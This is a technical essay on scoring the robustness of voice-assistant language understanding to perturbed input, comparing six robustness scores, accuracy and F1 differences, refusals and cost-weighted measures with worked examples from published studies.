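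An R1 for intents and an R1 for frames therefore describe different sets of commands, so testers should report the size of D with each. To isolate the effect of the looser test, a tester can keep the domain from the strict test and change only the comparison a = b. With the domain fixed, R1 can't fall either.

### Whole frames, slots and parts of graphs

Whole-frame comparison penalizes commands with many slots. If a frame has five slots and each independently has a 95% chance of staying the same, the whole frame stays the same only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Slots in real commands aren't independent, but a command with more slots still has more places where its frame can change.

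Whole frames can also hide opposite changes. Suppose a system misunderstands the room in the original command and the temperature in the perturbed one:

| Outcome | Expected | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room | bedroom | kitchen | bedroom | I→C |
| temperature | 18 | 18 | 80 | C→I |
| whole frame | bedroom, 18 | kitchen, 18 | bedroom, 80 | I→I |

A tester who wants to repair the system learns more from the first two rows, but the last row is the relevant one for the user, who wanted a bedroom at 18 degrees.

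Researchers in structured prediction, where the output is a tree or graph, have faced the same choice. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) counted cases that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong, both for complete graphs and for their smaller parts. In one example, a request for directions has four labelled spans of words, and the new model gets three right. The model fails if the complete graph has to be correct, but scores 75% if each span is counted separately.

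Their results depended considerably on whether they compared words or complete sentences. Two parsers of sentence structure were almost level on individual words, at 91.76% and 91.81%, but about two points apart on complete sentences, at 63.88% and 65.83%. When the second parser replaced the first, it newly failed on a smaller percentage of words (2.14%) than of sentences (3.84%), but those new failures made up a larger share of its word errors (26%) than of its sentence errors (11%).

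Cai and colleagues gave both models the same text, so they could identify a span by the positions of its first and last words. Those positions can change when the text is perturbed. Adding "okay so" to the start of a command shifts every later word by two places, so a comparison by position would show changes throughout an otherwise identical analysis. The tester must first map the words of the new text to those of the old one.

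Comparing outcomes part by part makes the score depend more on how outcomes are represented. Arbitrary code numbers can stand in for whole outcomes, but they have no slots to compare. Slot-level scoring requires rules for how an outcome divides into parts, which parts correspond, and what to do when one is missing.

How missing parts are treated can change the result substantially. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) scores the names of a tool call's arguments separately from their values, and scores a value only if its name is right. If the expected call contains a room and a temperature and the system returns only the correct temperature, it gets a perfect score for values. It is safer to include every slot that appears in any of the three outcomes and treat "absent" as a possible value, so that the usual comparisons work for each slot.

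Slot-level scores are hard to compare between systems that divide commands into slots differently. One assistant may store "tomorrow at six" as a single slot and another as a date and a time, so the same misunderstanding could count as one change or two. A free-text answer has no slots unless the tester defines them.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores each tool call as a single outcome and divides it into parts only to diagnose failures. A call succeeds only if the tool, the arguments and the final result all match the expected values. For each failure, fixed rules look for the earliest step that went wrong, without using a model judge. If a system chooses the wrong tool and therefore fills in the wrong arguments, the rules can attribute the failure to the choice of tool.

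## How an outcome can change between the original and the perturbed input

Comparing both outcomes with the expected one first, and with each other only if both are wrong, sorts every sample into one of five kinds:

| b = e | a = e | a = b | Kind | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not needed | stable correct | nC |
| yes | no | not needed | C→I | n1 |
| no | no | no | I→I | n2 |
| no | yes | not needed | I→C | n3 |
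| no | no | yes | stable wrong | nW |

Every sample falls into exactly one of the five kinds, because the first two comparisons have four possible combinations of results, and the third splits only the combination in which both outcomes are wrong. The five counts therefore add up to N, the number of samples. Kubis and colleagues define the three kinds of change and report stable correct and stable wrong samples together as a single count of unchanged samples.

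A voice assistant could produce all five:

| Kind | Original and perturbed text | Expected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable correct | turn off the hall light / turn of the hall light | hall light off | hall light off | hall light off |
| C→I | set the thermostat to eighteen / set the thermostat to eighty | thermostat to 18 | thermostat to 18 | *thermostat to 80* |
| I→I | add milk to my list / ad milk to my list | milk on shopping list | *reminder: milk* | *web search: milk ad* |
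| I→C | is it gonna rain / is it going to rain | weather forecast | *play the song "Rain"* | weather forecast |
| stable wrong | play some jazz / play sum jazz | play jazz | *play podcast* | *play podcast* |

### What each kind means for whoever uses the outcome

If the outcome stays correct, the user never notices the perturbation. A change from correct to incorrect (C→I) is a failure caused by the perturbation, since the request would have worked in its original wording.

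An I→C change helps the user, but it is weak evidence of a good system. In the example, the recogniser happened to turn "gonna" into "going to", which the understanding model can handle. The user gets the forecast, but the system will still play the song for anyone who types "gonna".

Getting the same wrong outcome for both inputs points to a problem with accuracy, not robustness. The assistant wrongly plays a podcast whether or not the user misspells "some", so training it to cope with spelling errors won't help.

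An I→I change makes no direct difference to a user who wanted milk on a shopping list and got something else both times. Many testers don't record it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares a model's answers to maths problems with a cache switched on and off, recommends a table with four cells: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. The last cell combines I→I changes with wrong answers that stayed the same.

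The distinction can matter to software that receives the outcome. Suppose an understanding model always returns alarm times one hour early, and the developers have added a module that moves every alarm one hour later. For "wake me at six", the model returns 5:00 and the alarm rings at six. There are three possibilities when the wording changes:

| Outcome after | Kind | When the alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
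| 5:00 | stable wrong | 6:00, as the user wanted |
| 4:00 | I→I | 5:00 |
| 6:00 | I→C | 7:00 |

Only the stable wrong outcome gets the user up on time. Kubis and colleagues note that this kind of post-processing is common in industry.

A later module can also learn from data to depend on an earlier module's errors. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which two classifiers pass their outputs to a third. The errors of the first two follow a pattern that lets the third classify everything correctly. Replacing one of the first two with an error-free version makes the third less accurate, even after retraining, because the errors carried information that the third needed.

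Wu and colleagues also found that improving one model could make another worse in a realistic driving system. When the error of a distance-estimation model fell from 1.28 to 1.21, the average precision of one car detector that relied on it fell from 39.9 to 38.8. This time, the likely cause was that the new model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were.

Both examples involve replacing a model, whereas a perturbation changes the input, with no chance to retrain the later module. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Kubis and colleagues measured how often I→I changes harm a voice assistant. A tester should therefore find out how the later modules handle wrong outcomes before choosing among the six scores, some of which penalise I→I changes.

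### What a difference in accuracy hides

The system is right on the original text for the stable correct and C→I samples, and right on the perturbed text for the stable correct and I→C samples. So:

accuracy before = (nC + n1)/N

accuracy after = (nC + n3)/N

change in accuracy = (n3 − n1)/N

Each repair (I→C) cancels one failure (C→I), and n2 doesn't appear. N can include samples whose text the perturbation left unchanged, because a system that always gives the same outcome for the same text is stable on them.

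Here are two invented systems tested on 1,000 commands:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| stable correct | 880 | 810 |
| C→I | 20 | 90 |
| I→I | 0 | 25 |
| I→C | 0 | 70 |
| stable wrong | 100 | 5 |
| **accuracy before** | 90% | 90% |
| **accuracy after** | 88% | 88% |

Both systems lose two percentage points of accuracy, but system A fails on 2.2% of the commands it originally got right, while system B fails on 10%. The perturbation changes 20 outcomes for system A and 185 for system B.

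The two accuracies limit n1. Each system got 100 commands wrong on the original text, so it can have at most 100 repairs. Since n1 = n3 + 20, each system must have between 20 and 120 failures. In general, n1 can exceed the net loss by at most the number of samples the system originally got wrong. For a system that is 99% accurate on the original text, repairs can offset failures on at most 1% of samples. The accuracy difference can therefore be much more misleading for mediocre systems than for excellent ones.

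The counts that Kubis and colleagues published contain a striking example of I→I changes disappearing. They tested one model that names the domain of a command and another that names its intent, using two speech synthesisers, FastSpeech and Tacotron:

| Model and synthesiser | C→I | I→I | I→C | n3 − n1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| domain, FastSpeech | 133 | 14 | 16 | −117 | −3.9 points |
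| intent, Tacotron | 134 | 37 | 17 | −117 | −3.9 points |

The last column comes from dividing by the 2,974 test commands, and it agrees with the reported rounded drop of 0.04 for each row. The accuracy differences are identical even though the second row has more than twice as many I→I changes. The larger number may partly be because the dataset has 60 intents but only 18 domains, which gives the intent model more wrong labels to switch between.

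Repairs and failures can also cancel completely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *RoboCasa-Shift* for a robot controller doing kitchen tasks in a simulator. They ran each task twice with the same starting state and random seed, changing only one condition. Turning the camera by up to two degrees did not change the success rate, but the outcome changed in 8 of the 80 pairs, with four failures and four repairs. Dimming the lights to 60% raised the success rate by 2.5 points, with seven repairs and five failures. They warn against treating repairs as evidence that a perturbation improves robustness.

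Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same effect with paraphrases. They graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the grade for each original question with the most common grade across its different wordings. On 385 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% by either grade. The reported percentages imply that 22 questions stopped being correct and 22 others became correct. Another 45 switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. In all, 89 grades (23%) changed, while accuracy stayed the same.

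### Why a difference in F-score is hard to read

The F-score depends on three counts for each label: items that correctly receive it (true positives), items that receive it but shouldn't (false positives), and items that should receive it but don't (false negatives). Precision falls as false positives increase, and recall falls as false negatives increase.

Kubis and colleagues work out what a single changed outcome does to these counts. Let α be the label that the system returned before the perturbation and β the label it returned after:

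| Change | Counts for α | Precision and recall for α | Counts for β | Precision and recall for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→I | one fewer true positive, one more false negative | both fall | one more false positive | precision falls, recall unchanged |
| I→I | one fewer false positive | precision rises, recall unchanged | one more false positive | precision falls, recall unchanged |
| I→C | one fewer false positive | precision rises, recall unchanged | one more true positive, one fewer false negative | both rise |

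There are exceptions at the extremes. For example, if α has no false positives, its precision stays at 1 after a C→I change as long as some true positives remain.

The table shows that precision for α can rise because the system replaced a wrong label with either the right one or another wrong one. Precision for β can fall because the system changed a correct outcome to an incorrect one or replaced one incorrect outcome with another. A tester who sees only the new precision can't tell which happened.

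The size of the effect also depends on how common the labels are. In terms of the counts, with TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an assistant handles many podcast requests and few audiobook requests. The perturbation makes it label five requests for music as audiobooks instead of podcasts, and changes nothing else:

| Label | TP | FN | FP before | FP after | F1 before | F1 after |
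|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| podcast | 90 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| audiobook | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| **average** | | | | | **0.89** | **0.75** |

All five changes are I→I, so accuracy stays the same. But the average F1 for these two labels falls by about 0.15, because five false positives lower the F1 of a rare label much more than that of a common one. If the system had switched from audiobook to podcast instead, the average would have risen by the same amount. A large drop in average F1 could therefore come from many failures or from a few harmless changes that affected a rare label.

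This example uses macro-averaging, which averages the F1 of each label. Micro-averaging instead adds up the counts for all labels and then computes one F1. If every item has exactly one expected label and exactly one predicted label, each error adds one false positive and one false negative, so micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy. Repairs then cancel failures again, and I→I no longer affects the result.

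Slots differ because a command can have several, and the system may miss some or invent others. Kubis and colleagues report that micro-averaged F1 for slots fell from 0.80 to 0.61 with each synthesiser. We can't tell from that drop how many commands had been entirely right and then failed. There were 507 with one synthesiser and 509 with the other.

### Refusals and missing outcomes

A system may also return nothing, decline a request or produce output that the next program can't read, such as a tool call with a missing bracket. The five kinds still apply, since each of these outcomes either matches the expected one or doesn't.

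Sometimes the expected outcome changes from an answer to an abstention. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gives language models tax problems that the researchers have deliberately made defective. A model should abstain on these problems, and it fails if it still returns the answer to the original problem. The study separately reports abstentions, answers within 10% of the original answer, and other wrong numbers.

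When the dataset expects an action, it is often useful to separate missing outcomes from incorrect ones. That gives a table with three rows and three columns:

| | After: correct | After: incorrect | After: no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: correct** | stable correct | C→I | C→none |
| **Before: incorrect** | I→C | stable wrong or I→I | I→none |
| **Before: no outcome** | none→C | none→I | still no outcome |

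The middle cell (I→I) still requires the comparison a = b. The original scheme counts C→none as C→I, none→C as I→C, and both I→none and none→I as I→I. If the tester treats all missing outcomes as the same, the bottom right cell (none→none) counts as stable wrong. The accuracy formula still holds if n1 includes C→none and n3 includes none→C.

Deciding which replies belong in the last column takes care. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether language models give up their answers when a user objects. Models appeared to withdraw 0.9% of their answers with one wording of the objection and 25% to 30% with three others. In a second round of grading, between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, turned out only to reject something in the objection. For example, when the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed,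 models replied that they had no friends. A tester who put all the apparent withdrawals under "no outcome" would greatly overstate how often the models gave up an answer.

Unreadable outcomes raise a similar problem, because it may be unclear whether the system was about to answer or refuse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) grades replies that hit a length limit in two ways, first all as abstentions and then all as wrong. One of its main findings held under both gradings. The same check works for robustness. If two systems keep their order under both gradings, the unreadable outcomes don't affect the comparison.

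### Is a refusal as bad as a wrong outcome?

For a voice assistant, C→none is usually better than C→I. If the assistant says it didn't understand a thermostat command, the user can repeat it, but if it wrongly sets the thermostat to 80, the user may not notice until the room is hot.

One way to express the difference is a scoring rule that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes in some of its prompts. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A system with probability p of being right should answer only if p − (1 − p)L is positive, that is, if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Under this rule, the changes have the following effects:

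| Change | Effect on the score | With L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C→I | −(1 + L) | −4 |
| C→none | −1 | −1 |
| none→I | −L | −3 |
| I→none | +L | +3 |

With L = 3, a change from correct to wrong is four times as bad as a change from correct to refusal. If L = 0, the two are equally bad, as they are in accuracy.

The choice of L can reverse a conclusion. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, the share that GPT-3.5 answered correctly fell from 9.1% to 7.1%. The share it answered wrongly also fell, by 8.8 percentage points, because the model declined to answer more often. The paraphrases therefore lowered accuracy but improved the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 0.23 points.

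No single value of L suits every command. If someone asks the assistant to call an ambulance, a refusal may be almost as bad as calling the wrong number. Counting refusals as harmless would also give a good score to a system that refuses every perturbed request, since it would never make a C→I change. Reporting C→I and C→none separately is safer because it lets readers decide how to weight each one.

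Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, directly limits changes from a correct answer to no answer (C→none). Zhang starts with a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about images, then adds the ability to abstain. The comparison is between two versions of a system on the same input rather than one system on two inputs, but the changes in outcome can be sorted the same way.

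In ReFrain, a simple classifier estimates whether a question is answerable, using the scores that the model gives to possible first words of its answer. Zhang then uses a separate set of labelled questions to find the highest threshold for this estimate that loses no more than a chosen share of previously correct answers. If the estimate for a new question falls below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The method can therefore turn a correct answer into a refusal, but never into any other wrong answer.

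Zhang compared this veto with two methods that retrain the model. One of them, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, also gives the model information about how well the image and text match. The test included 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones:

| Method | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | – | – | 54.6% |
| veto, no losses allowed during calibration | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
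| veto, 0.5% losses allowed during calibration | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 62 | 41 | 64.7% |
| ordinary training on abstention examples | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

EmbLoRA's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points because 41 corrections offset most of the 62 losses. The veto's eight losses were all refusals, whereas a retrained model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

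The veto can't correct wrong answers, and it abstains on fewer unanswerable questions than ordinary training does. Its advantage was also smaller on a separate set of 912 answerable questions about new images, where the veto lost no correct answers and ordinary training lost only four while correcting five wrong ones. Ordinary training also abstained correctly 4.9 points more often than the looser version of the veto.

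In a robustness test, a veto like this would turn some C→I changes, but also some stable correct samples, into C→none. Zhang's limit on lost answers comes from unperturbed questions and may not hold for text with typing or recognition errors, because such errors could lower the classifier's scores. Anyone using the method for a voice assistant should therefore count the lost answers again on perturbed commands.

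## Six robustness scores and when each one fits

The five counts describe a system's behaviour fully, but a tester who wants to compare systems or follow one over time usually needs a single number. Kubis and colleagues define six. In all of them a C→I change counts against the system. The tester has to decide about the other two kinds of change. An I→I change can count against the system or drop out of the calculation. An I→C change, or repair, can do either of these or count in the system's favour. Two options combined with three give six scores:

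| | I→C counts against | I→C left out | I→C counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I→I counts against** | R123 | R12 | R123+ |
| **I→I left out** | R13 | R1 | R13+ |

Each digit stands for a kind of change that counts against the system: 1 for C→I, 2 for I→I and 3 for I→C. A plus sign means repairs count in its favour.

### The formulas

| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R123 | (nC + nW) / (nC + nW + n1 + n2 + n3) | share of all outcomes that stay the same |
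| R12 | (nC + nW) / (nC + nW + n1 + n2) | the same share, with repairs left out |
| R123+ | (nC + nW + n3) / (nC + nW + n1 + n2 + n3) | share of all outcomes that stay the same or become correct |
| R13 | nC / (nC + n1 + n3) | of the samples the system got right at least once, the share it got right both times |
| R1 | nC / (nC + n1) | of the samples it got right on the original text, the share it still got right |
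| R13+ | (nC + n3) / (nC + n1 + n3) | of the samples it got right at least once, the share it got right on the perturbed text |

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The denominator is the size of the domain D. If D is empty, the score is undefined, as R1 is when a system gets every original text wrong.

All five counts here cover only samples whose text actually changed, because unchanged samples would raise the score without testing anything. The tester also has to decide what counts as a change. If adding a capital letter or a final full stop counts, D may fill up with trivial edits, and a system that ignores case and punctuation will look more robust.

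### All six scores for one classifier

For their domain classifier with the FastSpeech synthesiser, Kubis and colleagues counted 133 C→I, 14 I→I and 16 I→C changes. (The domains it names, such as email, have nothing to do with D.)

They did not publish nC and nW for the changed texts, but both can be calculated from the published figures. With 163 changes in total, the published R123 of 0.8583 requires 987 stable samples, because 987/(987 + 163) = 0.8583 and neither 986 nor 988 rounds to that value. Similarly, R1 = 0.8759 and n1 = 133 give nC = 939, which leaves nW = 48. The total is therefore 1,150 changed texts. The researchers also had an annotator check a random 10% of the changed texts, and that sample contained 115, which supports this total.

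| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R123 | 987 / 1,150 | 0.8583 |
| R12 | 987 / 1,134 | 0.8704 |
| R13 | 939 / 1,088 | 0.8631 |
| R1 | 939 / 1,072 | 0.8759 |
| R123+ | 1,003 / 1,150 | 0.8722 |
| R13+ | 955 / 1,088 | 0.8778 |

All six values match the published ones to four decimal places. They exclude the 1,824 of 2,974 test commands that the recogniser returned unchanged. Including those commands would have raised R123 from 0.8583 to 0.9452.

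The choice of score shifts the result by only about two percentage points here, because most of the changes were C→I, which every score treats alike. That difference could still reverse a close comparison if one team reports R123 and another reports R13+.

### Leaving out I→I also removes the stable wrong samples

R12 leaves out repairs by removing only the 16 I→C samples. R13 leaves out I→I changes by removing every sample that the system got wrong both times, so it removes the 48 stable wrong samples along with the 14 I→I samples.

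A tester could remove only the I→I samples, which would give 987/1,136 = 0.8688 instead of 0.8631. But then a sample with two wrong outcomes would raise the score if the outcomes were the same and leave it unchanged if they differed, so it could never lower the score. Removing both kinds of sample avoids this.

The consequence is that leaving out I→I does not always make a score more lenient. Let w be the share of stable outcomes among samples that the system got wrong both times:

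w = nW / (nW + n2)

For the classifier, w = 48/62 = 0.774. R123 is then a weighted average of R13 and w:

R123 = (1,088 × 0.863 + 62 × 0.774) / 1,150 = 0.858

R13 is therefore higher than R123 only if it is also higher than w, that is, if the system's wrong outcomes are less stable than the rest. Multiplying out gives the condition in terms of the counts, and the same steps work for the other two columns of the first table:

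- R13 > R123 only if nC·n2 > nW·(n1 + n3)
- R1 > R12 only if nC·n2 > nW·n1
- R13+ > R123+ only if (nC + n3)·n2 > nW·n1

The classifier meets all three. For R13, the two sides are 939 × 14 = 13,146 and 48 × 149 = 7,152.

An invented system with nC = 500, nW = 400, n1 = 50, n2 = 20 and n3 = 30 fails all three:

| | I→C counts against | I→C left out | I→C counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I→I counts against** | R123 = 0.900 | R12 = 0.928 | R123+ = 0.930 |
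| **I→I left out** | R13 = 0.862 | R1 = 0.909 | R13+ = 0.914 |

This system gets 45% of the original commands wrong, but its wrong outputs rarely change (w = 0.952). Counting I→I changes against it adds 400 stable wrong samples to the domain but only 20 changes, so its scores rise. Kubis and colleagues describe R1 and R13+ as their most permissive measures. This holds for all their published results, but for this system R12 and R123+ are both higher.

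Two orderings hold for any system:

R123 ≤ R12 ≤ R123+

R13 ≤ R1 ≤ R13+

Moving from R123 to R12 removes n3 from the denominator, which cannot lower the fraction. Moving from R12 to R123+ adds n3 to both the numerator and the denominator, which cannot lower a fraction between 0 and 1. The second line works the same way. The scores in one line have no fixed order relative to those in the other. The counts nW and n2 appear only in the first line, so a very large nW pushes those three scores towards 1 and a very large n2 towards 0, while the scores in the second line do not change.

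### What a repair is worth

"Counts in favour" is a weaker reward than it may appear. Suppose that 10 of the classifier's 48 stable wrong samples had become correct on the perturbed text instead. Most people would call that an improvement, or at least harmless. The scores would move as follows:

| Score | Before | With 10 more repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R123 | 0.8583 | 0.8496 | −0.0087 |
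| R12 | 0.8704 | 0.8692 | −0.0012 |
| R123+ | 0.8722 | 0.8722 | 0 |
| R13 | 0.8631 | 0.8552 | −0.0079 |
| R1 | 0.8759 | 0.8759 | 0 |
| R13+ | 0.8778 | 0.8789 | +0.0011 |

When a system repairs a mistake it would otherwise have repeated, only R13+ rises. R123+ stays the same because it counts both outcomes as favourable. R12 is supposed to leave repairs out, but it falls because the repeated mistake had counted in the system's favour as a stable sample. R1 also stays the same, and it is the only score that disregards the change.

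### A later module that uses every outcome

Kubis and colleagues match each score to a use. They recommend R123 if a later module relies on the outcome whether or not it is correct, and R123+ if that module behaves properly whenever it receives a correct outcome.

Both recommendations follow from the formulas, given their assumptions. Both scores count I→I changes against the system, which makes sense if the later module has adapted to particular mistakes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that users also develop ways of coping with a language model's known errors, so a new version that makes different errors can annoy them even if it makes no more errors. Their extended flip rate counts C→I and I→I changes between two versions of a model and divides by all samples. Apart from that denominator, it equals 1 − R123+.

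They argue for this effect on users but do not measure it. It may also be weaker for perturbations. Users have time to learn the mistakes of a model they have used for months, but they can learn little from a recogniser that garbles a command differently each time.

The penalty for repairs, which distinguishes R123 from R123+, is harder to justify. One argument for it is that a later module may be unable to use better input. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one model places items as points on a plane and a later model separates two classes of items with a straight line. An improved first model places the points more accurately, but a straight line no longer separates them well, so the later model gets worse even after retraining. But in that example the whole set of outcomes changed. A module behind a language understanding model already receives correct outcomes for most commands,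 and one more is unlikely to make it perform worse.

R123+ therefore seems the better default for a module that was built to receive correct outcomes. R123 is safer if nobody knows what uses the outcomes, because nobody can check whether an unknown module handles a repair well. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that read a model's predictions from files or logs without the model's maintainers knowing.

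### A module that corrects errors

R12 is recommended for a model followed by a module that corrects wrong outcomes, such as a set of handwritten rules. Whether R12 fits depends on how the rules affect outcomes that are already correct.

Suppose the assistant tends to play a podcast when someone asks for jazz, and a rule turns that particular wrong outcome into the right one. The rule leaves correct outcomes alone. Then:

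| Kind | What the user gets | Treatment in R12 |
|---|---|---|
| stable wrong | jazz both times, thanks to the rule | in favour |
| I→C | jazz both times, the first time thanks to the rule | left out |
| I→I | jazz, then perhaps an audiobook, for which there is no rule | against |
| C→I | jazz, then something wrong unless a rule happens to cover it | against |

R12 fits this case fairly well. It penalizes C→I changes a little too heavily when the rules would catch them, and it gives slightly too little credit for repairs, which serve the user as well as a stable outcome would.

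It fits badly if the correction applies to everything. With the earlier module that moves every alarm one hour later, a repair makes the alarm ring at the wrong time. R123 is the right score in that case because it penalises the repair. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* warns about stacking models that correct one another, because improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

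If the correcting module is available, the tester can run it and use the corrected results as b(s) and a(s) instead of guessing which changes the module can correct.

### Regression checks on a speech recogniser

A regression check looks for things that worked in the old version of a program but fail in the new one. Kubis and colleagues recommend R1 for such checks when the speech recogniser changes and the understanding model stays the same, because R1 tracks how many samples become incorrect due to speech recognition.

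The formula does not quite do that. R1 is a proportion, not a volume, and its domain contains only commands whose text the recogniser changed. A different recogniser changes different texts, so both the numerator and the denominator move. The researchers' own figures show the effect. They tested the same classifier and synthesiser with two recognisers, Whisper and Wav2vec 2.0, and the arithmetic used above recovers the size of each domain:

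| | Whisper | Wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts changed | 1,150 | 2,170 |
| Domain of R1 | 1,072 | 2,002 |
| C→I changes | 133 | 407 |
| Share of R1's domain that failed (1 − R1) | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Share of all 2,974 commands that failed | 4.5% | 13.7% |

Wav2vec 2.0 caused three times as many failures as Whisper, but the failure rate implied by R1 is only 1.6 times as high. Wav2vec 2.0 also altered many more commands without changing the outcome, and those harmless errors enlarged the denominator.

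R1 can even fall when the recogniser improves. Suppose an old recogniser alters 1,000 commands that the model originally got right, and 100 of them fail, so R1 is 0.90. An update then removes errors that were mostly harmless. The new recogniser alters only 400 of these commands, and 60 fail. R1 drops to 0.85, although 40 fewer commands fail.

A fixed denominator solves this problem. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing one model with another, divides the number of C→I changes by the total number of samples and calls the result the negative flip rate. If the test set stays the same, reporting n1 alone would work just as well.

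R1 can also miss commands that a new recogniser breaks, because it compares each recogniser with the original text, not with the previous recogniser. Two versions could each break 100 commands, with none in common, and get the same R1 even though 100 commands that used to work when spoken have stopped working. To catch this, the tester can let b(s) be the outcome with the old recogniser and a(s) the outcome with the new one, and count C→I changes between them. R1 is better suited to comparing understanding models that receive the same transcripts, because then the recogniser can't change which texts are in the test.

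### Typed and spoken input

Some assistants accept both typed and spoken commands and should treat them alike. For these, Kubis and colleagues suggest R13, or R123 if I→I changes could disturb a later module.

This choice makes sense because neither way of entering a command is the original, so a measure of consistency shouldn't depend on which outcome the tester calls "before". Swapping "before" and "after" turns every C→I change into an I→C change and vice versa. R13 and R123 stay the same, because n1 and n3 appear in them only as a sum. The other four scores change unless n1 and n3 are equal. For the classifier, the swap would raise R1 from 0.876 to 939/955 = 0.983.

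Here, R13 is the share of commands that work in both forms, out of those that work in at least one. It covers only commands that the recogniser altered, so it understates how consistent users will find the assistant overall.

An assistant can have a high R13 and still work badly on both forms of a command. If it gets ten commands right in both forms and all the others wrong in both, R13 is 1. *Towards an Error Robust Spoken Language Understanding System* proposes the stricter criterion that a robust model must do well on both the correct transcript and the recogniser's text. The corresponding figure is the share of all altered commands that the system gets right in both forms, nC/(nC + nW + n1 + n2 + n3), which is 81.7% for the classifier. A company choosing an assistant for both kinds of input should look at this figure as well as R13.

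### A model tested on its own

Kubis and colleagues consider R13+ sufficient if no later module matters, and describe it as the counterpart of the difference in accuracy. Both measures count repairs as good and I→I changes as irrelevant, but repairs cancel failures in the accuracy difference and not in R13+.

The invented systems A and B, which both lost two points of accuracy on 1,000 commands, illustrate this. If the perturbation changed the text of every command:

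- System A: R13+ = (880 + 0) / (880 + 20 + 0) = 0.978
- System B: R13+ = (810 + 70) / (810 + 90 + 70) = 0.907

R13+ is more informative than the accuracy difference it is meant to match. However, a repair adds to both the numerator and the denominator, which slightly dilutes the failures, so R1 suits a tester who wants to know only how many working commands break.

None of the six scores shows which system handles the largest number of perturbed commands correctly, and a system that always gives the same answer can score 1 on all six. A tester who mainly wants to know which system gets the most perturbed commands right should use accuracy on the perturbed text, much as Kubis and colleagues ranked the entries in their 2023 competition by exact match.

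### Costs in place of equal weights

Each of the six scores gives equal weight to every change it penalises. If a score penalises both, turning a correct thermostat setting into a wrong one counts as much as replacing one useless answer with another. This equal weighting is a convention that makes the scores easy to compute. Nothing in the method justifies it, and different weights can be used instead.

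Let c1, c2 and c3 be the costs of a C→I, an I→I and an I→C change. All six scores then have the same form:

score = 1 − (c1·n1 + c2·n2 + c3·n3) / |D|

|D| is the size of the domain D. Each of c1, c2 and c3 is 1 if the score counts the corresponding kind of change against the system and 0 if it doesn't. For R12, for example, c1 and c2 are 1, c3 is 0, and D contains everything except repairs.

A cost-weighted score allows any values. It is simplest to keep every changed text in D, so that changing a cost doesn't also change the denominator, and to set c1 = 1, so that the other costs are fractions of the harm done by a C→I change. For the classifier:

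| c1, c2, c3 | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | every change is equally bad (R123) | 0.858 |
| 1, 1, 0 | repairs are harmless (R123+) | 0.872 |
| 1, ½, 0 | an I→I change does half as much harm as a C→I change | 0.878 |
| 1, 0, −1 | a repair makes up for a failure | 0.898 |

In the last row, 1 minus the score is (n1 − n3)/|D|, the loss of accuracy on the changed texts. The accuracy difference therefore also depends on a choice of how much each outcome counts. It makes the rather strong assumption that helping one user fully compensates for failing another.

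Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, reject that assumption for a related problem. They consider someone who has stored a model's labels for a huge collection of images and must decide which labels to replace whenever a better model appears. In their example, a photo library search that used to work starts to return the wrong pictures, which bothers the owner even if the new labels are better on average.

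They give a C→I change a positive cost and an I→C change a negative one, and replace a label only if the expected cost is below zero. If p(old) and p(new) are the estimated probabilities that the old and new labels are correct, this means:

replace only if p(new) / p(old) > cost of C→I / benefit of I→C

With a ratio of 10, the new label must be more than ten times as likely to be right as the old one. The table shows what happened to labels for 25,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image collection, after 16 updates in which every image could be re-evaluated:

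| Rule | Final accuracy | C→I changes over all updates |
|---|---|---|
| always take the newest label | 79.2% | 24,214 |
| cost ratio 2 | 77.1% | 3,368 |
| cost ratio 5 | 77.1% | 2,520 |
| cost ratio 10 | 77.0% | 2,112 |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 10 prevented more than a third of the remaining failures with almost no loss of accuracy, so an owner of these images wouldn't need to know the ratio precisely. The choice of ratio mattered more on ObjectNet, a harder collection. When the rule could re-evaluate only a tenth of the images at each update, the same increase cut failures from 427 to 122 but lowered final accuracy from 20.7% to 17.2%.

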